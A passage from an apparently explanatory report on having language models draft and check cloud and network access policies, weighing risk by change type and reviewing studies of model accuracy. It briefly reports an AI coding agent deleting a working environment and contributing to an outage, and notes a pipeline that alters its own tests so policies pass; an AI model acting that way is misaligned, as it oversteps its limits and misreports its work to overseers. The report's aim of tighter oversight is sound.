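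If no one approves the change, the last check has to be software that the model cannot alter. The AWS service that writes Cedar rules can also enforce them through a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and checks it against the rules before letting it through. In December AWS announced another service, Greenlight, to stop agents from exceeding their limits, as ICTjournal's *AWS lance de nouveaux outils pour fiabiliser et sécuriser les agents IA* (2026) reports. Guardrail policies can do a similar job in a cloud account.

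Such limits stop only what somebody thought to forbid. If Acme forbids its agent to make any storage public, the agent can still mistakenly give ReportJob access to all of `finance/*`. Writing tighter limits takes work that companies tend to put off. Only a quarter of Zorz's respondents named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, fewer than named any other control. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organizations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells security products, but his description also fits how administrators treat the broad grants they mean to narrow later.

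An agent can also work fast enough to repeat a mistake across hundreds of policies before anybody checks. Even a single action can do serious damage, as when Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a working environment and contributed to a 13-hour outage.

### Why leaving the work to people is also risky

A company that hands no access changes to the model will still have access mistakes, many of them because nobody has got around to making a change. Suppose 200 people a month leave Acme or change jobs within it, and administrators take ten days on average to remove the access they no longer need. Even if the administrators make no errors, each month's changes leave a total of 2,000 days of unnecessary access, during which someone with a stolen password could use it. Software that removed the access within an hour would cut the total to about eight days.

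Microsoft warns that attackers can exploit inactive guest accounts and permanent permissions. It adds that AI agents inherit unnecessary privileges, so "today's identity backlog becomes tomorrow's agent security problem". Microsoft sells products to clear that backlog, but the argument is sound, because an agent that works with an employee's access can also use any permissions the employee should no longer have.

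Xu and colleagues found that people also make mistakes in the changes they do get to. In Microsoft's trial, administrators without the agent scored only 0.15 at finding missing policies, which suggests that many organizations have gaps nobody has noticed. If a model makes half as many mistakes as the people it replaces, and checks catch the same share of mistakes from each, keeping people on the work doubles the number of mistakes that get through.

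Removing access is the most promising work to automate. If an agent removes access that someone needs, that person will usually complain and an administrator can restore it. Microsoft's recent previews make recovery easier. One prevents permanent deletion of critical Entra objects for seven days after someone first deletes them, and another keeps daily backups for up to 30 days. Removing Deny statements or rarely used roles, such as one for restoring backups, is less safe to automate.

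Much of this work doesn't need a language model. Entra has guest policies that check whether an account is inactive or has lost its sponsor, then take an action the customer has chosen. A fixed rule gives the same answer each time, and a person can read it in advance. The backlog is a strong reason to automate, but it is a reason to use a language model only where the job requires interpretation, such as working out what access a vague request calls for.

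### Sorting changes by the damage they can do

The same model can be safe enough for one change and too risky for another. Three properties of the change matter most.

How much of a change to hand to the model depends on the change's reach, its reversibility, and whether it alters who can grant access. Reach is how many people or programs gain access, and to how much sensitive data. Reversibility is how fully the company can undo the effects, including any copying or deletion that happened before somebody noticed. Ordinarily, granting too much access exposes a fixed set of data, but someone who can rewrite policies can give themselves more. The administrator then has to find every grant made in the meantime as well as restore the original policy.

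An example with invented numbers shows how much the type of change can matter. For each class of change, the expected yearly loss is

loss = changes × over-grant rate × share missed by checks × average cost of a missed over-grant

Suppose a model makes 1,000 changes a year for Acme. It grants too much access in 2% of them, and the checks miss 10% of those mistakes.

| | Changes to test data | Changes to granting rights |
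|---|---|---|
| Changes per year | 900 | 100 |
| Over-grants | 18 | 2 |
| Over-grants missed | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Average cost of each | $2,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $3,600 | $400,000 |

Changes to granting rights make up one tenth of all changes but account for 99% of the expected loss. Even if the model became ten times as accurate at these changes and no better at anything else, their expected loss would still be $40,000 a year, about eleven times that of changes to test data.

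The formula also shows where a human review is worth paying for. Suppose a review costs $50 and reduces the share of missed mistakes from 10% to 2%. For test data, each review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.08 × $2,000 = $3.20, so reviewing every such change wastes money. For granting rights, the same review prevents an average loss of $3,200. Acme would spend $5,000 a year reviewing those 100 changes and avoid $320,000 in expected losses. Reviewing the other 900 would cost $45,000 and avoid only $2,880. It could also make reviewers less careful with the important changes by mixing them in with many routine ones.

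These results depend heavily on the cost figures, which are the hardest to estimate. The cost is an average over all missed over-grants, most of which never lead to a breach. An average of $2 million could mean a 10% chance of losing $20 million, for example, which is too pessimistic for many companies. At an average of $20,000, the changes to granting rights would cost $4,000 a year, close to the figure for test data, though each one would still be ten times as risky. The formula also leaves out the costs of delays and of access that the model wrongly withholds, both of which can be large and can favor automation.

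A good record is less reassuring than it seems. At 0.2 missed over-grants a year in changes to granting rights, Acme has about a 67% chance of going two years without one. An administrator might then conclude that the model no longer needs review, even though its error rate hasn't changed. Automation can also increase the number of changes by making them easier. If the model halves the over-grant rate but Acme makes three times as many changes, the expected loss rises by 50%.

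For Acme, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Change | Main consideration | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Give a test program access to made-up data | Little harm if wrong | Apply unattended |
| Remove a former employee's access | Delay is risky, and mistakes are usually noticed | Apply unattended, after the personnel system confirms the departure |
| Let ReportJob read `finance/2026/` | Confidential data, and nobody can recall copied files | Apply after approval |
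| Open a storage bucket to the public | Unlimited reach | Draft |
| Change a trust policy, a guardrail policy or permission to edit policies | Can lead to further grants | Draft |

Ordinary software should classify each change by examining the change itself, because a model that misunderstands a request may also misjudge its risk, and the person asking has a reason to call it routine. In AWS, the software can look for Permissions management actions, edits to trust policies and, where access depends on tags, changes to tags. It also has to check what a role can already do, since letting a test program take on ReportJob's role would give that program access to the finance files.

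## Turning a request for access into something that can be tested

Before anyone can check a change, somebody has to say exactly what it should do. People rarely ask for access that precisely. Suppose Acme's finance team had written only "let the reporting job read the finance files". An administrator would have to settle at least four questions:

| Question | Reasonable answers |
|---|---|
| Which files? | This year's accounts, every year's accounts, or everything under `finance/`, including payroll |
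| Which job? | The nightly program, or also the copy its developers use for testing |
| What counts as reading? | Opening files, or also listing their names |
| For how long? | Indefinitely, or until the 2026 reports are finished |

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 readings. Each fits the request and leads to a valid policy.

For *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) interviewed network staff at three universities and examined 100 help-desk requests about access. Most of the requests were ambiguous without context. For example, "our gitlab" identifies a server only if the reader knows who is asking.

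A model given such a request may settle the question without mentioning it. In one of the researchers' test cases, a lab technician has written programs on his PC and wants to deploy them to a server. The expected answer lets him connect only from that PC. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, left out this limit in 60 of 100 runs, though it was right 99 times when the request named the person, the PC and the server. The expected answer is debatable, because the request specifies where the programs are but only hints at where he should connect from.

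### Test requests and general rules

A specification removes this doubt by stating the intended access precisely enough to test. It can contain test requests, each of which pairs one concrete access attempt with the decision it should receive, and general rules that cover many requests at once. For ReportJob it might look like this:

| Form | Example | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed test request | Read `finance/2026/09/ledger.csv` | Under-grants |
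| Denied test request | Read `finance/2025/ledger.csv` | An over-grant somebody thought of |
| Denied test request | Read `finance/2026-draft/budget.csv` | A pattern that lacks its final slash, `finance/2026*` |
| Denied test request | Delete `finance/2026/09/ledger.csv` | Too many actions |
| General rule | In `acme-data`, ReportJob can only read objects whose names begin with `finance/2026/` | Over-grants nobody thought of |

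The model's wide draft from the first section passes the allowed test and fails the test for the 2025 ledger. Denied tests work best when they request access just outside the intended boundary, as these do. If a draft wrongly exposes 1% of the files that ReportJob shouldn't read, there is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that 20 randomly chosen denied tests will all miss the mistake.

The general rule doesn't depend on choosing the right examples. In symbols, for every request (δ, a, r, e) in which δ is ReportJob and r is in `acme-data`,

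Allow(δ, a, r, e) ⇒ a = `s3:GetObject` and r begins with `finance/2026/`

No one can try every such request, so Acme needs a policy checker, which uses logic to work out what a policy allows. The checker has to examine ReportJob's effective access, not only the role's own policy.

A specification needs allowed tests too, because a policy that allows nothing passes every denied test and satisfies the general rule. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a model translate written rules into Rego, the language of a widely used open-source policy tool, and generated tests for the 371 policies that compiled. The policies passed 98.9% of the denied tests but only 82.2% of the allowed ones. Because the policies deny access by default, the 98.9% is weak evidence that they are correct. The researchers attribute most of the failed allowed tests to the tests rather than the policies,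 so someone has to check the generated tests as well.

### The Verifiable Synthesis Paradox

If Acme has to write all this down anyway, it may not need a model. Vatsa and colleagues call this problem the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. Existing tools can compile a complete and unambiguous specification into a policy without a model, but if the specification is ambiguous, nobody has a correct answer to check the model's interpretation against.

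They also tested whether a model can follow a specification it wrote itself. Each model explained 587 AWS policies and then, in a fresh conversation, rebuilt each policy from its explanation. The best model produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time. The researchers treat each explanation as a complete specification, but it may have left something out, so a failure could come from either the explanation or the rebuilding.

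The first half of the paradox is correct for ReportJob. The general rule and the requirement to read everything under `finance/2026/` determine the policy exactly. A template with blanks for the bucket and folder would produce that policy more reliably than a model, and with less computation.

A system that does use a model supports the same conclusion. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, describe software that turns written requirements into policies in AWS's Cedar language. Before a model writes the policy, AutoCedar builds a target from two kinds of limit. A floor is a set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set it must not go beyond. If L contains everything in the floors and U everything within the ceilings, a policy P passes when

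L ⊆ requests allowed by P ⊆ U

The researchers point out that joining the floors gives a policy that passes every check AutoCedar has calculated, so the model's final draft adds nothing to correctness. The model is useful earlier, when it works out what the requirements mean and proposes the conditions that make up the floors.

A model can still help when a complete specification exists, if checking a policy is easier than writing one. Suppose Acme has a policy of 60 statements that has grown over several years, and wants a readable one that allows exactly the same access. The old policy is a complete specification, so a checker can compare each rewrite with it, and if one fails, the model can simply try again. A rule such as "no bucket may be public" is also easy to state and to check across thousands of policies, but knowing the rule isn't enough to write them.

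A partial specification can still rule out mistakes, so the second half of the paradox is too strong. Acme's finance team may know that the report needs the 2026 accounts and must never include payroll, without having decided about 2025. The policy must then allow `finance/2026/*` (the floor) and may allow at most everything under `finance/` except payroll (the ceiling). A checker can reject the model's wide draft because it exposes payroll, even though the team hasn't decided about the other files. Under least privilege, access to those undecided files is refused by default until somebody shows a need for it.

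To resolve undecided cases, AutoCedar prompts a reviewer to say whether the requirements list every permitted case for each combination of user type, action and resource type. It skips the question where the text already makes the answer clear. If the list is complete, the ceiling drops to match the floors, so the policy can permit only the listed cases.

The researchers tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements for which they had a correct policy. AutoCedar's policy matched the correct one in 178 cases, against 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies passed all of AutoCedar's checks but were still wrong, because the target they were checked against was wrong. In 17 of them, a floor required access that the correct policy denies, so the policy granted too much. The paradox therefore remains in a smaller form, since the checks caught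 drafting errors but not misunderstandings of the requirement.

AutoCedar may do worse in practice than in these tests, because a model wrote the test requirements from exact specifications, which made them clearer than most real documents. The researchers also haven't yet tested how well human reviewers decide which targets to approve.

Some misunderstandings begin with the vocabulary used to write the policy. In one of AutoCedar's examples, band members should be able to download the tracks on their album. If the system records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download them. Later checks can't detect this because they use the same vocabulary, which has no term for the band a user belongs to.

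### Asking before drafting

Checking a draft against the original request won't settle what the request meant. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (Shastri, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for household devices that turns a finished policy back into plain text and asks a model whether it means the same as the user's request. This can catch a draft that names the wrong device. But "ReportJob may read files under `finance/`" is a fair paraphrase of "let the reporting job read the finance files", so Acme's wide draft could pass. It makes more sense to ask the requester, provided the question is useful.

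*Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks users questions to clarify their requests. It works with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from text files. Terraform's own validation does little to show whether a draft is right, since about 90% of the models' drafts passed it whether or not they matched what the user wanted. The system instead has a model write several drafts, finds where they differ, and turns one difference into a yes/no question. It then discards the drafts that conflict with the answer and repeats the process.

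To choose the question, the system measures how evenly each difference splits the drafts. If a share p of them has some feature, the expected information from asking about it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Asking about the 2025 accounts yields one bit of information if five of ten drafts for ReportJob include them, but only 0.47 bits if one draft does. K yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2ᴷ possibilities, so separating all of Acme's 24 readings would take at least five questions.

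On 300 deliberately vague tasks, this method reproduced the structure of the intended configuration better than four other ways of choosing questions. A model that could see the correct configuration played the user, so it always knew the answer, whereas a real requester may not know, for example, whether the job needs to list files.

Ranking questions only by how much information the answers would provide is also risky for access changes. The system drops differences where nearly all drafts agree, and if every draft makes the same wrong assumption, it has no difference to ask about. It would also ask about an even split over a harmless setting before a nine-to-one split over payroll. The ranking should also account for how much damage a wrong answer could do. The system should ask some questions every time, such as whether payroll is included.

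The requester may also be the wrong person to answer. The finance team knows what data its report needs, but whoever is responsible for payroll should decide whether the team may use that data in the report. In the design by Wessner and colleagues, the owners on both sides must approve a change, so a student from one lab can use another lab's robot arm only if both labs agree. Logs can also help by showing which files the reporting job has opened.

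### Where to put a new network rule

Some requests leave a question open even when every word in them is precise. AWS combines policy statements without regard to their order, but a router reads its access control list from the top and applies the first rule that matches. Suppose the list protecting Acme's finance server begins like this:

1. Deny laptop `10.2.8.14` access to anything, because it has a virus.
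2. Deny contractors, `10.2.0.0/16`, access to the finance server.
3. Permit the whole company, `10.0.0.0/8`, to reach the finance server.

Acme hires a team of auditors as contractors and gives them the addresses `10.2.8.0/24`, which include the infected laptop. Somebody asks a model to let the auditors reach the finance server. The model writes a correct rule, but its effect depends on where it goes:

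| Position of the new rule | Infected laptop | Other auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Above rule 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Between rules 1 and 2 | Refused | Allowed |
| Below rule 2 | Refused | Refused |

The middle position is probably what Acme wants, but the request doesn't mention the laptop. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking the user about a concrete case. In its tool, Clarify, a model writes only the new rule. Ordinary analysis software then finds an input for which two positions give different results and shows the user both outcomes. Here, Clarify could ask whether `10.2.8.14` should reach the finance server, and then whether `10.2.8.15` should. If the user answers no to the first question and yes to the second, the new rule goes between 1 and 2.

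The number of questions grows slowly with the number of conflicts. If the new rule conflicts with k existing rules, it has up to k + 1 meaningfully different positions. Asking about the middle one each time eliminates half of those that remain, so ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ questions are enough, or seven for 100 conflicts. This works only if some position gives the user what they want. If Acme wanted to admit the infected laptop and refuse the other auditors, no position would work, and Acme would need a narrower rule.

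The same problem affects route maps, the ordered rules that decide which routes a router accepts or passes on. In an example from Mondal and colleagues, a new rule accepts routes to `100.0.0.0/16` that carry a certain label. With the new rule at the top of the list, the router accepts a route that an older rule would reject first if the new rule were at the bottom.

Rules conflict often enough to be worth handling. At one university, 37.7% of 11,088 access control lists contained overlapping rules with opposite actions. The figure falls to about 18.6% without the simple cases in which one rule covers everything another does, such as a final rule that denies all traffic. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of models in network operations, identifies overlap and priority as the most common sources of ambiguity and recommends recording the user's answers before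 the model drafts anything. Clarify is an early prototype that can compare only the top and bottom of a route map. In its trial on a small invented network, building 14 route maps took 17 answers.

Network teams commonly put new rules at the top, which in Acme's case would let the infected laptop in. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Xumi, a system that also puts new rules at the top but first asks which traffic should stay under the old rules. Xumi tries not to ask about conflicts that make no difference. For example, a new rule that blocks some traffic may overlap with an old one that permits it, but if a rule above the old one already blocks that traffic, the new rule changes nothing. People are more likely to read the other questions if these are left out.

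A university network operator told the researchers that staff deploy new rules and fix conflicts when users report them. Users will report lost connections but probably not the infected laptop's new access.

### Taking the specification from existing code

The people who built an old application may no longer be around to answer questions about access, but its code may still show who they meant to have it. Reparo, a system by Mostofa and colleagues, uses this evidence both to write a policy and to test it, without anyone having to supply a specification.

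The researchers tried Reparo on the same 228 projects whose own policies so often failed validation. These projects use Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA (a language that derives access from relationships such as ownership). Reparo first searches each project for code, comments and documentation about permissions. One model writes a policy from this material, and the language's official validation tool reports errors for the model to repair. A model from a different company then uses the same material to write test requests, each with an expected decision and the lines that support it. Reparo runs these tests against the generated policy. Neither model is given the developers' own policy, though Reparo uses its text to guide the search in OpenFGA and Rego projects.

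The ranges below cover two policy-writing models, and for agreement also two test-writing models:

| | OpenFGA | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 75 | 53 | 100 |
| Valid after repair | 100% | 99.1–100% | 99.0–100% |
| Decisions that agree with the tests | 98.2–99.6% | 82.0–86.5% | 76.3–80.2% |
| Tests that people judged correct | 96.9% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| Share of the policy that all the tests together exercise | 75.0–82.7% | 70.6–75.3% | 76.5–82.1% |

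Generating a policy and its tests costs $0.55 to $1.57 per project and takes about five minutes. These models can clearly write valid policies, but they have more trouble writing ones that make the right decisions. The gap between policy languages probably comes from how hard the tested decisions were. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more.

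Two people reviewed a random sample of 390 tests, 130 for each language, checking among other things whether the project's code, comments and documentation supported the expected decision. This is a good check on the test-writing model, but it can't establish that the code does what its owner wants. The tests also left at least a sixth of each language's policies unexercised, so a mistake there would not affect the agreement figures.

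Using models from different companies makes it less likely that both will make the same mistake, but both still read the same evidence. Suppose ReportJob's program opens everything under `finance/` because a developer copied the line from another project. One model writes a policy for `finance/*`, the other treats access to the 2025 accounts as correct, and every test passes. Reparo adds to this risk by instructing the policy-writing model to follow the code when sources disagree. If the documentation limits access to "this year only" but the code does not, the policy will reproduce the bug.

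Agreement between two models is a poor measure of their shared errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each model decides 10% of requests wrongly, independently of the other. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of requests, and only 1.2% of the decisions they agree on are wrong. Now suppose the evidence also misleads both models on 5% of requests. Agreement rises slightly, to 83%, even though 7.2% of the agreed decisions are now wrong.

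In one of the cases Mostofa and colleagues examined, the developers of a photo-sharing application had let a single user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. Reparo's policy let any signed-in user view it and passed all 16 tests. The researchers count this as a sensible generalization, and the album's name supports that reading. But if the developers meant to admit only one person, the policy grants too much access and the tests failed to catch it.

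Reparo looks again when a policy and a test disagree. In a bookstore application, a test expected a refusal where the policy allowed access. On the second look, Reparo found a comment in the code that gave that user an exception for that book, so it changed the test. The comment shows that somebody once wanted the exception, but not whether the shop still does. If both models had relied on an outdated comment from the start, the policy and the test would have agreed, and Reparo would not have looked again.

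The tests are still a good way to start a conversation with the data's owner, who can answer "May ReportJob read the 2025 ledger?" without knowing a policy language. The researchers estimate that reviewing a test takes 30 to 60 seconds, so an owner could review 50 in under an hour. The owner should answer based on what the business needs now, before seeing what the code allows.

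## How well models write and repair policies

Even when a request is clear, a model can write a policy that doesn't do what was asked. Researchers have measured how often this happens by giving models lists of access requests to allow or deny, having them rebuild policies from explanations the models wrote themselves, and asking them to fix policies that don't work. Models have generally produced valid policies more reliably than correct ones. Many of the experiments used old or small models, so current models may have lower error rates. The kinds of mistake found in the experiments are more likely to persist than the error rates.

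### Writing a policy from a list or a description

*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) describes an early test of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers gave it 100 lists of 35 to 180 access requests, with each request marked "allow" or "deny", and asked it to write an AWS policy for each list that would make the same decisions. Every policy was syntactically correct, and on average the policies classified 83.82% of the requests correctly.

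This result is weaker than it seems, because most of the requests should have been allowed. Each list had 30 to 150 requests to allow and only 5 to 20 to deny. A policy that allowed everything would score about 88% on a list in the middle of both ranges, which is higher than GPT-4's average. A combined score also doesn't show how many of the mistakes were over-grants. A researcher repeating the test should score the two kinds of request separately.

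The lists were also harder than real requests in one way, because the researchers combined actions and file names at random. This left no pattern, such as "this year's accounts", for GPT-4 to find. GPT-4 had the most trouble with long lists that mixed many kinds of request.

The same study also tested descriptions instead of lists. The researchers took 47 policies, 40 from AWS user forums and seven they had written themselves, and a software engineer described each one in two ways. The loose description was an ordinary sentence, such as "Alice should be able to read objects in the public bucket." The structured description put the same permission in a fixed form, `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`. GPT-4 wrote a policy from each description, and software compared the access allowed by the new policy and the original.

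With the loose descriptions, most of GPT-4's policies allowed some requests that the originals refused and refused others that the originals allowed. With the structured descriptions, GPT-4 wrote a more precise policy in most cases.

Vatsa and colleagues attribute the poor results to imprecise descriptions, so some mismatches may have been reasonable readings of a sentence that fitted several policies. The structured form removes much of this ambiguity, but it is also subject to the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox, because GPT-4 only has to translate it.

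### Rebuilding a policy from its explanation

In the round-trip test, models rebuild policies from their own explanations rather than from human descriptions. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, used software to check whether each rebuilt policy allowed exactly the same requests as the original. Each model also read the original policy and predicted its decisions on 20 requests, ten that the policy allowed and ten that it denied.

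Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did much better at rebuilding policies than other models. All the reasoning models except Claude rebuilt 86.4–93.7% of the policies correctly. Claude rebuilt only 36.0% correctly, and the models without reasoning rebuilt between 15.4% and 45.8%.

Vatsa and colleagues attribute Claude's result to limits in its architecture, but the experiment can't show this. Claude might, for example, have made the same small change to most of the policies it rebuilt, which a different prompt could have prevented. Its explanations don't help settle the matter. The researchers also had each model explain its rebuilt policy, and measured how similar in meaning this explanation was to the first one. Claude scored well even though most of its policies didn't match. A measure of general similarity can easily miss the difference between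 "files under `finance/2026/`" and "files under `finance/`", which matters a great deal for access.

The models were much worse at predicting decisions. The reasoning models got between 59.1% and 67.9% right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 2

A score of 67.9% therefore corresponds to knowing about 36% of the answers, and a score of 59.1% to knowing about 18%.

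Grok 3, a model from xAI, rebuilt 93.7% of the policies but got only 67.9% of the predictions right. A likely reason is that a model can rebuild a policy one statement at a time, by putting each statement into words and then translating it back. To predict a decision, it has to work out which statements apply to the request and how they combine.

This is a warning for anyone who uses a model only to explain policies. Even if one of these models could accurately describe every statement in the policy, it would have been unwise to ask it whether ReportJob can open a certain file. Ordinary software can answer that question exactly. Vatsa and colleagues recommend using models to explain results that software has already worked out, as their tool PolicySummarizer does.

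The test also has fewer independent cases than its size suggests, because its policies are all versions of 41 originals from AWS forums, about 14 of each. If a model mishandles some feature of an original, it will probably get many of the variants wrong too. In the extreme case, where all versions of a policy succeed or fail together, the test has only 41 independent results. The gap between 86.4% and 93.7% would then be three policies, which is too few to justify choosing one model over another. The gap between 36.0% and 86.4% would still be about 21 policies, which is too many to dismiss as luck.

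### Denials and conditions in Rego

A test from September 2026 shows which parts of a written rule a model tends to lose. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had Claude translate 372 access rules from English into Rego in two ways. One was to give Claude the rule in a single prompt with a request for code.

The other was a pipeline in which Claude first identified who may do what, to which data and under which conditions. Software compared these parts with a list of terms the organization uses, and Claude then wrote the Rego. If the policy failed a check, Claude received the error and could try again, up to three times.

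The pipeline produced a policy that passed all the researchers' checks for 50.3% of the rules, against 15.3% for the single prompt. Most of this difference comes from rules for which the single prompt produced no code. It returned a policy for 77 of the 372 rules, while the pipeline attempted 206 and rejected the others because they didn't clearly identify a person, an action or a resource. On the 77 rules both methods attempted, 90.9% of the pipeline's policies passed, compared with 74.0% of the single prompt's.

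All 77 policies from the single prompt compiled, but many of them left out something important:

| What the rule required | Rules | Correct with one prompt | Correct with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid an action | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Limit access to a record's owner | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Limit access by status, such as "pending" | 9 | 5 | 9 |

If a model leaves the owner condition out of a rule that lets patients read their own prescriptions, they can read everyone's. The failed prohibitions were harder to spot. Claude often wrote only a default that refuses access, with no rule forbidding the action. The default works as long as nothing else grants access, but if another rule lets nurses change prescriptions, the default won't stop them.

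The counts are small, so a few different answers would change the percentages a lot. The pipeline also had an advantage in two of the three rows, because its software checks for the same conditions that the score measures. The software looks for phrases such as "their own records" and sends Claude an error if the policy lacks an owner condition. It does the same for status, but it doesn't check for other conditions, such as a limit to business hours.

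The overall figure of 50.3% may also be too high, because the pipeline changes some of its own tests. If a request meant to be denied meets every condition for access, the software alters the request until it fails one of them. This fixes badly written tests, but it can also discard a test that has just revealed that the policy grants too much access. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing their checks doesn't prove a policy matches the rule's meaning, and they plan to separate policy writing from test writing.

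### Repairing a policy that doesn't work

Administrators edit existing policies more often than they write new ones. Hall and colleagues tested this kind of work with CloudFix, their policy repair system. They searched 9,968 posts on an AWS forum and collected 282 valid but faulty policies. For each policy, they generated a list of access requests with the decision each should receive. A model then had up to five attempts to change the policy so that every request received the correct decision.

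Unlike an ordinary prompt, CloudFix first uses software to find the cause of each wrong decision: an Allow statement that admits a request it shouldn't, a Deny statement that blocks a request it shouldn't, or the lack of a statement allowing a request that should succeed. If Acme ran CloudFix on the wide draft for ReportJob with a test that denies access to the 2025 ledger, the model would receive the failed test along with the statement that mentions `finance/*`. In the comparison condition, the model received the same policy and requests but had to find the faulty statement itself.

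These are the results for CodeLlama-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters. A full repair is one that gets every request right:

| Requests in the list | Full repairs without the location | Full repairs with it | Average accuracy without it | Average accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% | 77.7% | 95.2% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% | 83.4% | 90.7% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% | 75.6% | 92.3% |
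| 50 | 0% | 2.5% | 62.4% | 66.3% |

Telling the model which statement was faulty helped a great deal with short lists of requests. It also reduced the number of attempts the model needed, which cut the average repair time with ten requests from 370 seconds to 137. The model's writing took almost all of that time, and the software that finds the faults and checks each repair took less than a second.

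The benefit nearly disappeared with 50 requests. Only seven of the 282 policies were fully repaired, and each of those had a single statement. The difference in average accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

A full repair becomes harder as the list of requests grows. If a model's errors were independent, it would have to get 98.6% of individual requests right to have an even chance of getting all 50. But average accuracy also fell sharply, so the strict standard explains only part of the decline. Each request involved a different combination of principal, action, resource and condition, and the policy had to cover all of them. In 46% of cases the model made no progress because it kept writing invalid JSON (the text format AWS policies use) until it ran out of room.

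Larger models might do much better with long lists. Hall and colleagues tested only models with three to eight billion parameters, partly because a company can run these on its own computers without sharing its policies. Even among these models, results varied widely. With 30 requests and the faulty statements identified, CodeLlama fully repaired 54.3% of the policies, while the other three models fully repaired between 6.7% and 13.8%.

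A full repair can still be wrong about requests that weren't in the list. A model can pass by naming every file individually, but then ReportJob fails as soon as someone adds a new one. It can also pass by using a wildcard that covers files it shouldn't. The researchers tested how repairs generalize with 15 new requests similar to one that the original policy had got wrong. The repaired policies decided 84.9% of them correctly when the model had the fault's location and 79.9% when it didn't. For Acme, new requests for files just outside the intended folder would be more informative.

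Software generated the lists of requests from each policy and reversed some of the expected decisions, so the repair counted as correct was not necessarily one that any user wanted.

The researchers also tried a more realistic source of requests for ten of the policies. GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, wrote the requests from users' descriptions of what they were trying to do. The policies CodeLlama repaired classified about 86% of these requests correctly, up from 47% before repair. But GPT-5 had also seen the corrected policy that an AWS engineer posted, which an administrator with a broken policy wouldn't have.

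### Security problems in generated cloud code

Companies often keep access policies in infrastructure code, such as Terraform files, alongside the settings for storage, networks and servers. Studies of this code have tested more recent models, but they count every kind of security problem, not just mistakes in access policies.

*Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), tested 11 models by having them write code for 458 tasks. If a validator found errors, the model received the error messages and could retry up to five times. With these retries, some of the recent models produced valid code for 80–90% of even the more complex tasks.

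The code still had security problems. Checkov, a scanner that compares code with a list of security rules, typically found between five and fifteen violations per script. Newer models did no better by this count, partly because they tended to create more resources for the same task, which gave the scanner more to check. GPT-5-mini's scripts had 3,925 violations, while those from the older GPT-4o-mini had 3,056. About three quarters of the violations were of low severity or informational, and none were critical.

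On the retries, the models fixed the errors of form that the validator reported, but the security problems stayed because no error message covered them. A model that receives only syntax errors as feedback on its access policies will probably also fix the syntax and leave the security problems.

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, also found that a model's ability to write valid code is largely separate from its ability to write secure code. WizardCoder-33B, an open model, wrote valid code 77.8% of the time, but its code never passed the security scanner Checkov. With detailed instructions about security, Claude Opus 4 wrote code that passed Checkov 23.1% of the time and another scanner, Trivy, 92.5% of the time. Because scanners can differ this much, a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rules the scanner applies.

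Neither study compared models with people. Shaw (2026) did so in *Compared to What?*, running the same three scanners on code from 12 model configurations and on 634 files written by people. The models' code had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as human files of similar size. The ratio was highest, at 4.9, for files with a single resource. It fell to 1.4 for files with 20 or more, where the difference between models and people could have been due to chance. The larger gap in small files is a concern for access changes, which are often short and may get only a quick review.

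The comparison has several weaknesses. Of the 100 tasks, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open port, so a model that followed the instructions would produce a finding. Without those tasks, the models' code still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as the human files. The human files were also written for different tasks. They came from three public collections of production-style and reference examples, and may have been revised more than a model's single attempt. Only 2,849 of the 38,803 findings in the models' code, about 7%, concerned identity and access management, so the ratio for access policies alone could be quite different.

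Shaw also found that turning on Claude's extended thinking reduced findings per resource by 13.2% on simple tasks. Telling the model to think step by step made no measurable difference. The effect of extended thinking may be limited because the model used a median of only 29 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning on these tasks.

The newest models in these studies include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No published study appears to test how well the strongest models from late 2026 write IAM policies. They may well make far fewer mistakes than these figures suggest, since the best reasoning model in the round-trip test was twice as accurate as the best model without reasoning. Until someone tests the newer models, a company can't assume that their error rates are low or that they match the older ones.

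### Five drafting mistakes and what a syntax check catches

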